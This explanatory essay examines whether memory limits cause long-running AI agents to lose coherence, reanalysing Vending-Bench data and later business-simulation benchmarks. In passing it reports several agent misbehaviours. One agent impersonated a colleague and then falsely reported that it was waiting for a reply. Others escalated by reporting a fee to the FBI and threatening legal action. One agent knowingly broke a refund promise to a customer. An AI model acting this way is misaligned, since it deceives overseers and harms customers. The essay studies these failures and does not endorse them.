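# Whether memory limits cause coherence collapse in long-running AI agents

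## How a long-running agent remembers, and six explanations for its collapse

A language-model agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop. On each pass, the model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then produces an action, such as a web search, a line of code or an email. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Developers use agents to write software and operate websites, and researchers have let them run simulated businesses, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes. In some long runs, the agent waits for goods that arrived days ago, sends the same message repeatedly or abandons its task, even though it handled similar steps without trouble earlier in the run.

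An agent may lose coherence over a long run for several reasons, and these call for different fixes. The obvious one is limited memory, because a language model can read only so much text at once and a long enough run produces more than that. But an agent can go wrong even when the text it is reading contains every fact it needs, and a mistake that is very rare at any single step becomes likely over thousands of steps.

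### One order, followed through the loop

A language model retains nothing between calls. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this statelessness in their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*. Anything an agent "remembers" during a run is text that the surrounding software, called the harness, has included again in the model's input.

An agent that runs a small shop might take ten steps a day. At step 40, on day 4, it orders 120 bottles of water, and the supplier confirms delivery for day 12. The harness appends the order and the confirmation to the history. At step 41 the model reads the whole history, including the confirmation, which is a good reason not to order more water.

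Engineers count such text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the text the model can read at one step. A harness may set a lower limit on it than the model's own, since longer input costs more. Suppose the limit leaves room for 20,000 tokens of history and each step adds 400, so 50 steps fit. The crudest way to stay under the limit is truncation, in which the harness drops the oldest part of the history whenever the allowed context is full. When step 90 is added at the end of day 9, the harness drops step 40, which contains the confirmation. On day 10 the agent sees a half-empty shelf and no record of an order, so it sensibly orders another 120 bottles.

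Instead of dropping old history, the harness can have the model summarise it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this compaction in its developer documentation. The documentation also describes a milder measure, which clears the bulky results of old tool calls but keeps the record that the calls took place. After clearing, the shop's agent would still see that it had written to the supplier, and it could open the reply again. After compaction, what the agent remembers depends on the wording of the summary. If "120 bottles, due day 12" is shortened to "restocked drinks", the agent loses details it needs, and the next summary will start from that one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls this gradual loss of rare details "summarization drift". Its example is an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly, which survives one round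 of summarising but tends to vanish by the third. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, but the difficulty is real because nobody knows at the time of summarising which detail will matter in three weeks.

External memory consists of notes, files or databases outside the context window that the agent reads and writes through tools. The simplest form is a scratchpad, free text that the agent writes for itself. At step 40, for example, the agent records its order as "water: 120 ordered, due day 12". On day 10, after the confirmation has left the window, it reads the scratchpad before ordering. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) includes a similar run, abridged, in which an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 finds a value by searching, saves it as a verified fact and then requests a reset of its own context. The new context starts with the question and the saved notes, and the agent continues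 from there.

All this works only if the agent writes the note, rereads it and keeps it up to date. Suppose the supplier writes on day 7 that the delivery will slip to day 15, and the agent reads the message but doesn't update the scratchpad. On day 12 it will find a note that is intact but false. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge often fails without visible signs because it still looks relevant to the task.

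### Collapse is not the same as a bad plan

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines coherence as the consistency of an agent's actions, across steps, with a single evolving picture of its goal and its plan for reaching it. Coherence collapse, then, is a lasting loss of purposeful, consistent behaviour in an agent that can do each individual step. An agent that orders water twice by mistake, then notices the surplus and skips the next order, has not collapsed, because the error didn't lead to a lasting loss.

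A poor strategy is different from a collapse. An agent that sells water below cost for 200 days, but reorders on time and keeps its books in order, has been coherent throughout even though it goes bankrupt. Profit alone cannot identify a collapse, because this agent's final bank balance may look the same as that of an agent that stopped opening the shop in the second month. *MerchantBench* (2026), a test in which agents run a simulated online store, separates operational from strategic coherence. Agents lose operational coherence when they intervene less and less in the store and fail to follow up their own decisions. Strategic coherence covers keeping to the goal and revising policy as evidence comes in. The operational failure is a collapse in the sense just given. MerchantBench also counts a failure to adjust prices to the season under coherence, but that failure is not a collapse.

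*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an odd collapse in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. None of the steps was hard, and two observations in the log showed what had gone wrong, but the agent didn't act on either.

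### What a memory limit can mean

"The agent ran out of memory" can refer to any of three claims. *Forgetting* is the claim that a needed fact has left the context window, as the confirmation did at step 90. *Length degradation* is the claim that the fact is still in the window, but the model uses long input less well than short input. For example, the confirmation is somewhere in a history of 600 steps, and the agent orders again anyway. Du attributes this to the model having to spread its attention over more and more tokens, and cites the finding that models recall material in the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end. *Lossy memory* is the claim that external memory fails because the agent did not write the note, did not read it, or has one that is wrong or out of date.

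Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. A larger context window reduces forgetting but allows more degradation from length, and shortening the history has the opposite effects. Neither makes the agent correct its scratchpad. Chen and colleagues complain that the literature confuses long context, a property of a model, with long horizons, a property of tasks, and long-term memory, a property of a whole system. An agent can have any one of these without the others.

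Some evidence suggests that agents often fail to use facts they have on record. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them, the record contained something that contradicted the agent's error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, which were short. In the larger of the two collections, the median was 33 steps for one group of runs and 9 for the other, so the figures provide little evidence about what happens at step 2,000. They do show that an agent can miss information in its record even when nothing has been truncated.

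Two further explanations do not involve losing facts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context. They hypothesize that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake. If this causes the collapse, the agent remembers too much, and truncation could even help by dropping the bad steps.

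*State tracking* means working out the current state of things from a sequence of changes. The shop's agent may have the order, the postponement, a partial delivery and forty sales all in view and still get the number of bottles on the shelf wrong. *Beyond Memory* (2026) makes the general point that a stored or compressed history is still only evidence, which the agent must use to estimate the present state. In the experiments in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), the agent's picture of the world usually failed before its actions became invalid.

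Failures in longer runs are more often collapses, but this doesn't show that memory limits cause collapse. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), which uses the term for coding agents that reach the right code and then fail to repair it, examined 914 failed repairs. Collapses made up 63.7% of the failures in the longest quarter of runs and 21.7% in the shortest. But as the paper notes, the length may be a result of the collapse, since an agent that keeps trying things without making progress also produces a long run. Even an agent that stayed equally reliable throughout would also fail more often in longer runs. One subtype of collapse made up 10 to 11% of the failures regardless of run length.

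### The constant-error baseline

The sixth and simplest explanation is that rare mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the same at every step and independent of earlier steps, it completes *N* steps without error with probability *p*^*N*. At 99.9% accuracy and 2,000 steps, this is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. Even an agent with perfect memory would therefore make at least one error in more than 86% of such runs.

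The same relation gives the number of steps *H* that the agent survives with probability *s*. Set *p*^*H* = *s* and take logarithms on both sides:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Chance of no error so far (*s*) | Steps at *p* = 0.99 | Steps at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 10 | about 105 |
| 50% | about 69 | about 693 |
| 10% | about 229 | about 2,301 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent attempt roughly ten times as many steps with the same chance of finishing without an error. To have an even chance of completing 2,000 steps without an error, the agent would need an accuracy of about 99.965% per step, or one error in about 2,900 steps.

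To favor any memory-based explanation over this baseline, we need evidence that the per-step error rate changes with something related to memory, such as when a fact leaves the window. The useful quantity is the hazard, the chance of an error at a given step if there has been none before. Forgetting and length degradation can both raise the hazard as a run goes on, but self-conditioning cannot, because it only affects steps after the first error.

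Researchers disagree about whether hazards are constant in practice. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 runs by ten models, reports that success rates fall faster than a constant hazard predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant hazard, it would have completed 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. Yet the average success rate across all ten models rose from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Neither a constant nor a rising hazard can produce an increase if the tasks differ only in length, so they must also have differed in difficulty.

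Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, or chance of failing, for each minute a human would need for the task, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord has since dropped the hypothesis because a later analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that hazards fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that success rates plotted against task length cannot show this. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but an agent has a 90% chance of surviving an hour on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 50% at one hour would give 25% at two, so the hazard would seem to fall as a task goes on.

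Zhao addresses this by running the same task several times and counting how often two runs both succeed. The method gives evidence against constant or falling hazards for five frontier models in the first release of data from METR, an organisation that measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times, and both results rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Chen and colleagues describe independent errors at a constant rate as a useful null model rather than an established law, which seems right.

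The formula also treats every error as fatal. Sinha and colleagues state that their derivation assumes the model never corrects itself. Wang and colleagues show how much this assumption matters with an example in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 0.05. Without recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also returns to clean with probability 0.25 per step, about six in ten survive, even though clean runs become contaminated at the same rate. The probabilities are invented, but the reasoning is general. The share of spells of contamination that end in failure is the failure probability divided by the sum of the failure and recovery probabilities, which here is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or one sixth.

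Losing memory can therefore do harm without causing the agent to make more mistakes. The shop's agent could discover its duplicate order the next morning and cancel it if the confirmation were still in its context window. Without the confirmation, it has nothing to check the second order against until 240 bottles arrive.

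## Vending-Bench: did agents fail when their context filled?

The claim that memory limits do not cause coherence collapse goes back to *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a study in which nine language models ran the same simulated vending machine business. Every model had runs that fell apart. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its context window filled, found almost no correlation, and suggested in their abstract that memory limits were not to blame. The study comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. Developers have since replaced all nine models, so the scores don't show how well current agents perform, but the argument from timing needs a closer look because anyone could apply it to newer agents.

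### The business and its memory

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, emails them to ask what they sell, and orders by sending product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and the goods reach the agent's storage a few days after the order. A second agent, which stands in for a human worker, moves goods from storage into the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season and the weather. Every action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

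A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it by final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices.

The harness truncates the history to its latest 30,000 tokens. To compensate, the agent has a scratchpad, a key-value store that holds entries under labels, and a vector database that finds stored texts by similarity of meaning. None of these memory tools has a set size limit, so an agent that used them well could keep any fact for the whole run. Most runs consumed around 25 million tokens, but that total counts text again each time the model rereads it.

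Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,217.93. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844.05. But Sonnet sold nothing in at least one of its five runs. On average, all nine models stopped selling before their runs ended. Sonnet stopped after 82% of the run, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the earliest, after 13%.

### Waiting for a delivery

Most of the breakdowns began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date it told the second agent to restock the machine. The simulation could deliver later in the day, in which case the second agent reported an error. A person would wait for the delivery notice or check the storage again that evening. The models instead tried to solve a problem that did not exist, and they rarely returned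 to running the business. One Sonnet run declared the business closed and reported the $2 fee to the FBI as cybercrime, while a Haiku run gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for that first mistake. The confirmation was only a few days old, and for eight of the nine models the context window took more than a month of simulated time to fill on average, so the email would normally still have been in view. The agent could also reread its inbox or call a tool that lists what is in storage. In the Haiku run, the agent checked storage once, before the supplier delivered the goods, and then wrote to the supplier every day without checking again.

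Poor state tracking explains these cases better. The agent had the expected delivery date but took it to mean that the goods had arrived. The abstract also lists forgotten orders among the failures, but the trace analysis does not examine one. The closest example is in Sonnet's most profitable run, where the agent ordered new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking from storage. It may have lost track of what it had, or it may never have made a habit of checking.

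Memory may have mattered more after the first mistake. In the worst o3-mini run, the model began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute, and it made no valid call for about 1,300 messages. A sliding window makes such a loop harder to escape, because failed attempts push older, successful tool calls out of view until the model may be reading little except its own errors. Truncation and self-conditioning would then both be sustaining the loop. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson suggested that repeated prompts from the harness might also be one reason for the failures. Whenever a model replies without using a tool, the harness sends it the same reminder to continue its mission.

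One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered without any improvement to its memory. By message 245, the model had declared the business a failure. More than 800 messages later, it reread an email and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to restock. It concluded that the goods had arrived, had the machine filled and made some sales.

### The day sales stopped and the day the window filled

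Backlund and Petersson asked whether long input alone could explain the decline. For each model, they calculated the average day when sales stopped and the average day when its history filled the context window.

| Model | Window full (day) | Sales stop (day) | Days from full window to end of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
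| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The Pearson correlation between the first two columns of figures is 0.167, which is close to 0. This measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the columns have no straight-line relationship.

Nine points are very few for a correlation, however. The paper gives no margin of error, but the nine averages are enough to calculate one. The usual method converts the correlation *r* into

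*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which comes to 0.169 here. For *n* points, *z* has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), or 0.408 for nine models. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range for *z* from −0.63 to 0.97. Converted back, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.56 to 0.75. The method assumes well-behaved data without extreme values, so even this wide interval is only a guide. The table is compatible with a strong positive relationship, with none, and with a fairly strong negative one.

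The result also depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, although its window did not fill until day 111. Excluding it raises the correlation to about 0.81. A rank correlation across all nine models, which limits the effect of any single extreme value, is 0.57. The paper does not report these correlations or the interval, which were calculated from its published table.

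Spoiling the pattern is not a good reason to drop Gemini 2.0 Pro, but its row may rest on fewer runs than the others. In the paper's summary of results, the model's average and lowest net worth are both $273.70, and its average and lowest sales are both 118 units. The only other row where the averages equal the minimums is the human's, and the human played once. Five separate runs are very unlikely to end on the same amount to the cent, so the point that lowers the correlation from 0.81 to 0.167 probably comes from a single run.

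The 0.81 correlation also doesn't prove that full windows stop sales. Both columns count simulated days, and models differ in how much text they process per day. Gemini 1.5 Flash filled 30,000 tokens in 9 days, or about 3,300 tokens a day, while Gemini 2.0 Pro took 111 days, at about 270 a day. Suppose the window had no effect, and every agent broke down after 60,000 tokens because by then it had made some rare mistake. An agent that uses 600 tokens a day would fill its window on day 50 and stop selling on day 100. One that uses 3,000 a day would fill its window on day 10 and stop selling on day 20. Across a group of such agents, the correlation would be 1 even though full windows caused none of the breakdowns.

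The cap on messages pushes in the same direction. A model that does a lot each day reaches message 2,000 in fewer days, so it has fewer days to sell. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok 4, which was tested after the paper, got through perhaps three times as many days because it often skipped ahead to the next morning. (The successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a full simulated year instead, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.) If an agent is still selling at message 2,000, the average seems to count the last day of its run as the day its sales stopped. The human's row gives 67 days until sales stopped, which was 100% of that run.

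Averages also hide what happened in individual runs. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale, and only one did well. The five runs averaged 15 days, or 75 days in total, so if the four bad runs lasted no more than three days each, the good run must have kept selling for at least 63. The model's context window took 9 days to fill on average. The table's difference of +6 days therefore probably combines four runs that failed before the window was full with one that lasted for weeks afterwards.

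Sales can also end without a collapse in coherence. An agent that runs out of money can't restock, even if it still understands its business. GPT-4o mini sold far fewer units when Backlund and Petersson started it with $100 instead of $500, and every run ended before day 100 when they raised the daily fee to $5. Such changes make sales stop sooner but have no direct connection with memory or coherence.

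A better test would find the agent's first false belief in each run and check whether the email that contradicted it was still in the context window. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach for software agents. It says engineers should keep the full record and mark the first consequential error, because a token count alone is not enough to diagnose a failure.

### What the timing can rule out

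The table provides some evidence that growing input was not the only cause of the decline. If it had been, agents should have gotten worse while the history was growing and stopped getting worse once it stayed at 30,000 tokens. But for seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the window was full, and for Sonnet the gap was 51 days.

Backlund and Petersson add that the models accept inputs of between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so 30,000 was well within their range. This argument is weaker, because a model may accept far longer inputs than it can use well. Backlund and Petersson note elsewhere in the paper that performance generally falls when more context is available.

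The argument from timing also has a gap, because the input stays long every day after the window fills. Suppose a model copes well with a few thousand tokens but has a 2% chance of breaking down on any day when it has to read 30,000. Such agents would last another 50 days on average after their windows filled, which is close to Sonnet's 51, and length would still be the cause. The table is evidence against harm from the growth of the input, but it can't exclude steady harm from input that is already long.

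If forgetting caused the failures, agents would fail late, since nothing leaves the window until it is full. For example, if an agent's window covers 50 days and it reads a supplier's email address on day 3, the address leaves the window on day 53. This does no harm until the agent next wants to write to that supplier, which might be on day 60 or day 70. In the table, an agent that failed in this way would have a positive difference, as seven of the nine models do. Only the two models with negative differences, Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, count against forgetting, because they stopped selling, on average, before they had lost any of their history.

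An agent's failure after its context window filled does not rule out memory as the cause, because a memory limit may not do its damage as soon as the agent reaches it. Sometimes the damage is immediate. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) describes an agent that inserted everything it had ever stored into every prompt while it worked through 5,000 tasks. With the model gpt-5.4-mini, which accepts at most 272,000 tokens, its success rate was low from the start but stayed above zero until the stored text reached 258,952 tokens. By the next check, the text had grown to 291,064 tokens, and the agent never succeeded again. The log contains 2,400 prompts rejected for being too long. The timing identifies the cause there because a prompt over the limit fails at once, but in Vending-Bench the harness drops the oldest text and the run continues.

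### How the claim grew

The most careful of the paper's three versions of the finding is in section 3.6, where Backlund and Petersson write that the data do not support the idea that the decline "can solely be explained by a growing input length". This is a fair reading of the table, despite the objections above.

Vending-Bench concludes that the breakdowns are not directly related to the context window filling up, because models generally stop selling "well after" that point. This is true of only some models in its table. Four kept selling for two weeks or more after their windows filled, three stopped two to six days after, and the other two had stopped before their windows were full.

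The abstract presents the lack of a clear correlation as "suggesting that these breakdowns do not stem from memory limits". A reader would naturally take "memory limits" to include facts that drop out of the window and notes that the agent fails to use. The timing test provides no useful evidence about either, because it addressed only whether length alone explains the breakdowns.

Backlund's later account of the result is hard to reconcile with the abstract. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, a host asked whether such breakdowns happen because the agent is near the end of its context window. Petersson replied that the first Vending-Bench used a sliding window, so the amount of context stayed constant. A little later, Backlund said that almost their main takeaway was that "very filled up context windows" crashed the models, and that AI companies were not yet training for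 long contexts at the time. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a table, but if full windows did crash these models, then a limit on how much text they could handle was at least part of the cause.

### Three window sizes

Changing the size of the context window is a more direct test than comparing dates. Backlund and Petersson did this with one model, GPT-4o mini, running it five times at each of three window sizes (10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens). The agents with larger windows did worse.

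If forgetting were the main problem, a larger window should have helped, because the agent would have kept each fact for longer. Backlund and Petersson take the result as a sign that more context makes performance worse. They may be right, but the experiment changed several things at once, since an agent with 60,000 tokens sees more old facts, reads a longer text and sees more of its own past mistakes. Length degradation and self-conditioning would both make the agent do worse with the larger window, so more runs of this design could not separate them. Separating them requires controlling the length of the input independently of its content, as *LOCA-bench* and other studies of controlled context growth do.

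Chance is also a plausible explanation. With the standard 30,000-token window, only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs ended with more than the starting $500, and the others failed early without significant sales. One more good or bad run would have changed the average a great deal. If the window made no difference and every run had a 40% chance of going well, two sets of five runs would still differ by at least two good runs about a third of the time. If all three windows were equally good, the smallest would still come first and the largest last in one experiment out of six.

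Five runs can still rule out a very large benefit. If the change from 10,000 to 60,000 tokens had raised the chance of a good run from 20% to 80%, the larger window would have had only about a 3% chance of producing no more good runs than the smaller one. The probabilities in these two paragraphs are illustrations, and the paper reports no such test. So it is unlikely that most of GPT-4o mini's failures came from forgetting that a window six times as large would have prevented. A moderate benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed. We also learn little from the experiment about Sonnet or o3-mini, which kept selling for longer after their windows filled and so had more time to lose something important.

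### Notes that the agent never read

Memory tools made up about the same share of GPT-4o mini's tool use with a 10,000-token context window as with a 60,000-token one, even though a smaller window should give an agent more reason to write things down. The person who played the game used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which stay useful for months and are awkward to find again.

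Sonnet wrote far more, adding a long summary to its scratchpad every day with the items sold, the state of the stock and a comment on whether the day had been good or bad. It never read any of this back. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the models usually added notes to the scratchpad but did not go back to them for information. Their use of the key-value store and the vector database was also unimpressive.

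Sonnet could see each summary only until the harness dropped the message containing it from the context window. The copy in the scratchpad stayed intact but had no effect, because Sonnet never opened it. Sonnet was therefore working with the last 30,000 tokens and whatever it could look up through its other tools. Failing to read stored notes is a form of lossy memory, so the unlimited storage that Backlund and Petersson provided does not show that the runs were free of memory limits.

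Even so, Sonnet had the highest average of the nine models. Its recent history seems to have been enough for most of the job, which is largely checking stock and ordering more. In its best run, it tracked average daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may itself have helped, just as models often reason better when they write out their steps. But Haiku also relied heavily on the scratchpad and hardly sold anything, so writing notes does not explain Sonnet's lead.

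Petersson said in the same interview that, in theory, an agent with good notes could manage with a window of only 10,000 tokens. Vending-Bench did not test this, because it did not require agents to read their notes before acting. If the harness had given Sonnet the relevant note each morning, the run would have shown whether the missing facts mattered. If Sonnet had still sent the second agent to fetch goods that had not arrived, unread notes could not have been the reason.

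## Later business simulations: newer models with small windows

Newer models have run the same kind of business for a full simulated year, still with a context window far smaller than their history. Andon Labs reports that the best of them no longer lose coherence. If that is right, a small window is not enough by itself to cause coherence collapse. But the models, the memory tools and the simulation all changed between the two studies, and any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

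### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. It keeps the original starting cash and daily fee, but the score is now the money the agent has after 365 days. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, the new version adds adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

A secondhand summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports that each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the harness automatically trims the history to fit a context limit of 69,000 tokens. The agent has tools for notes and reminders. Even if messages averaged only 200 tokens, 3,000 of them would total 600,000 tokens, almost nine times the context limit.

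In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average of $8,017 over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By mid-year the ranking had changed again. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Petersson showed Claude Opus 4.7 in first place, followed by Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

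When Opus 4.6 set its record, Andon Labs said in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* that most models had been terrible at long-term coherence when it created the test, but that the best ones no longer struggle with it. Andon Labs attributed Opus 4.6's lead to negotiating, pricing and finding good suppliers. One of its founders later told Latent Space that models now "survive the full year all the time".

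Surviving the year is weak evidence of sustained work, however. An agent that did nothing could pay the $2 daily fee for 250 days from its starting $500. If it made another $250 in the first month and then stopped working, it would still reach day 365 with about $20 left. An average of $8,017 is much stronger evidence, although one of the five runs could still have gone badly.

### Better notes, or better models?

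Vending-Bench 2 counts against the theory that any agent will eventually collapse once its history greatly outgrows its context window. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that theory, whatever else changed between the two versions of the benchmark. The older agents may still have collapsed for reasons related to memory.

The newer models may use their notes better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never reread its daily summaries. Andon Labs described Opus 4.6 as the first model it had seen "use memory intelligently", because the model went back to its notes to check which suppliers were good. If rereading notes prevented a collapse, that would support the view that memory limits caused the earlier failures.

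But if Opus 4.6 was the first model to use its memory well, Gemini 3 had already made $5,478 without doing so, which limits how much notes can explain. Good use of notes may have helped Opus 4.6 choose suppliers, but models could apparently get through the year without it.

Better state tracking could be another reason for the improvement. Most breakdowns in the original Vending-Bench began when an agent assumed that late goods had arrived. Deliveries in the new version can be late or fail altogether, so agents should face this problem more often, yet the best models cope with it. An easier simulation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

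The context limit also changed, from 30,000 tokens to a reported 69,000. The founders told Latent Space that the first version had no prompt caching, which saves money when successive calls begin with the same input. Version 2 has caching, which works poorly if the harness drops the oldest message at every step, so its harness probably removes history in larger blocks. If so, the input is often much shorter than 69,000 tokens, which could reduce any harm from long input.

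AI companies have also changed how they train models. If very full windows caused the early crashes, as Backlund believes, newer models may do better because they can use long texts that would have caused errors in older ones. The test can't separate this improvement from better note-taking or state tracking, because all three improved in the same models.

The contents of the context window may matter as well as how full it is. Andon Labs also runs a real vending machine at Anthropic's office, where it gave the agent running the machine a second agent as its chief executive. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night, and the messages became existential, religious and full of capital letters. One founder guesses that their context had filled up with each other's words instead of news from outside. With a newer Claude model, the two agents divide the work fairly sensibly. This is an anecdote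 about an unusual arrangement, but even with a large window, an agent that mostly reads its own side of a conversation has little to correct it.

Profits are a poor guide to the effects of memory limits. Petersson said that Claude Opus 4.8 did so much worse than Opus 4.7 that Andon Labs first suspected a fault in the test. He linked the drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. Nobody has tested that explanation, but if it is right, a model's earnings can fall sharply without its memory getting any worse.

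A broken promise can also look like forgetting even when the agent remembers the promise. In one Opus 4.6 run, the agent told a customer that it would refund her $3.50 and then did not send the money. In its reasoning, the agent recalled the promise and debated whether to keep it, since "every dollar counts".

### CEO-Bench: erasing the history every week

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days under a much harsher memory rule. At the start of each simulated week, or about 70 times in a full run, the harness erases the entire history of actions. The model keeps only its instructions and a memory file that it can edit. Chen et al. built their own harness because two open-source ones, OpenCode and Pi, did not manage context reliably enough for 500 days in early trials.

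The agent can still look up facts about the company in a database of 19 tables, which cover subscriptions, cash, support tickets and past settings. It can also save its own files. The database doesn't record the agent's reasoning, such as why it lowered a price or what it meant to try next, so the agent can recover that only if it wrote it down.

Sixteen models each ran the company three times, starting with $1 million. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended early because cash fell below zero. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 made $12.6 million in its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. These results are a stronger counterexample than Vending-Bench 2, since they show that at least some agents can manage a company for 500 days while losing their history every week.

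Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. The same model, with the same memory rule and the same random seed for the simulated market, can therefore succeed or fail depending largely on its own choices.

Several results suggest that poor strategy caused many of the bankruptcies. Weak models were already in trouble at the start. Every week, Chen and colleagues asked each agent to predict its cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 made much larger errors than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt after 36 days on average. When Chen and colleagues shortened the task to 50 days and told agents to maximise cash over that period, every model they tested still lost money.

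Because these failures came early, a slow decline over hundreds of days is unlikely to explain them. The memory rule could still have contributed, since the first erasure comes after only a week and a 50-day run includes about seven. The market also mattered, as the task was much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor without giving the model more memory.

A simple program also did better than every model. It kept prices, usage quotas and product tiers fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted server capacity to recent use. It finished with $15.8 million while remembering almost nothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Chen and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported the best, whereas an agent had to learn about the market during its run. Still, the program shows that a long memory was not necessary for a good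 result.

Backlund and Petersson judged breakdowns by the day sales stopped, so they would have counted some of the successful runs as breakdowns. In its best run, Sol gradually let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420, yet it ended with the second-highest balance of any model. Opus 4.8 had no customers from around the middle of its best run. Chen and colleagues describe it as shifting from growth to "harvesting", and it became more passive once it had built up cash reserves. Giving up customers with so much time left was probably a poor strategy, but it was a deliberate change of plan rather than a collapse.

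Coherence collapse is harder to judge in Claude Opus 4.7, which chose early on to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Its notes repeat that policy, so the agent stayed consistent. An agent that stops acting may be waiting by choice or may have lost track of its business, and only what it wrote beforehand can show which.

Changing the framework also made a large difference. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code and Sol did worse in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day than in the simple harness. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the tools' instructions, which are written for software engineering. The tools also manage context in their own ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory is the reason.

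### MerchantBench: the same memory rules for every model

*MerchantBench* tests eight models on running an online store for 365 simulated days, with a turn every 12 hours. Each model runs three times under each of two frameworks, so models can be compared under the same memory rules.

The simpler framework, ReAct, is a loop of reasoning and tool use. When its history reaches 160,000 tokens, the harness prompts the model to save important information and then keeps only the latest 30,000 tokens, the same amount as in the original Vending-Bench. The other framework, Hermes, is an open-source agent from Nous Research. It summarises long histories and adds tools for writing code, planning, storing facts and saving procedures as reusable skills.

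In the table below, net assets are in thousands of yuan. Activity is the share of turns in the agent's least active 30 days on which it used at least one store tool.

| Model | Net assets, ReAct | Net assets, Hermes | Activity, ReAct | Activity, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.89 | 52.93 | 99.4% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.89 | 35.56 | 45.0% | 31.7% |
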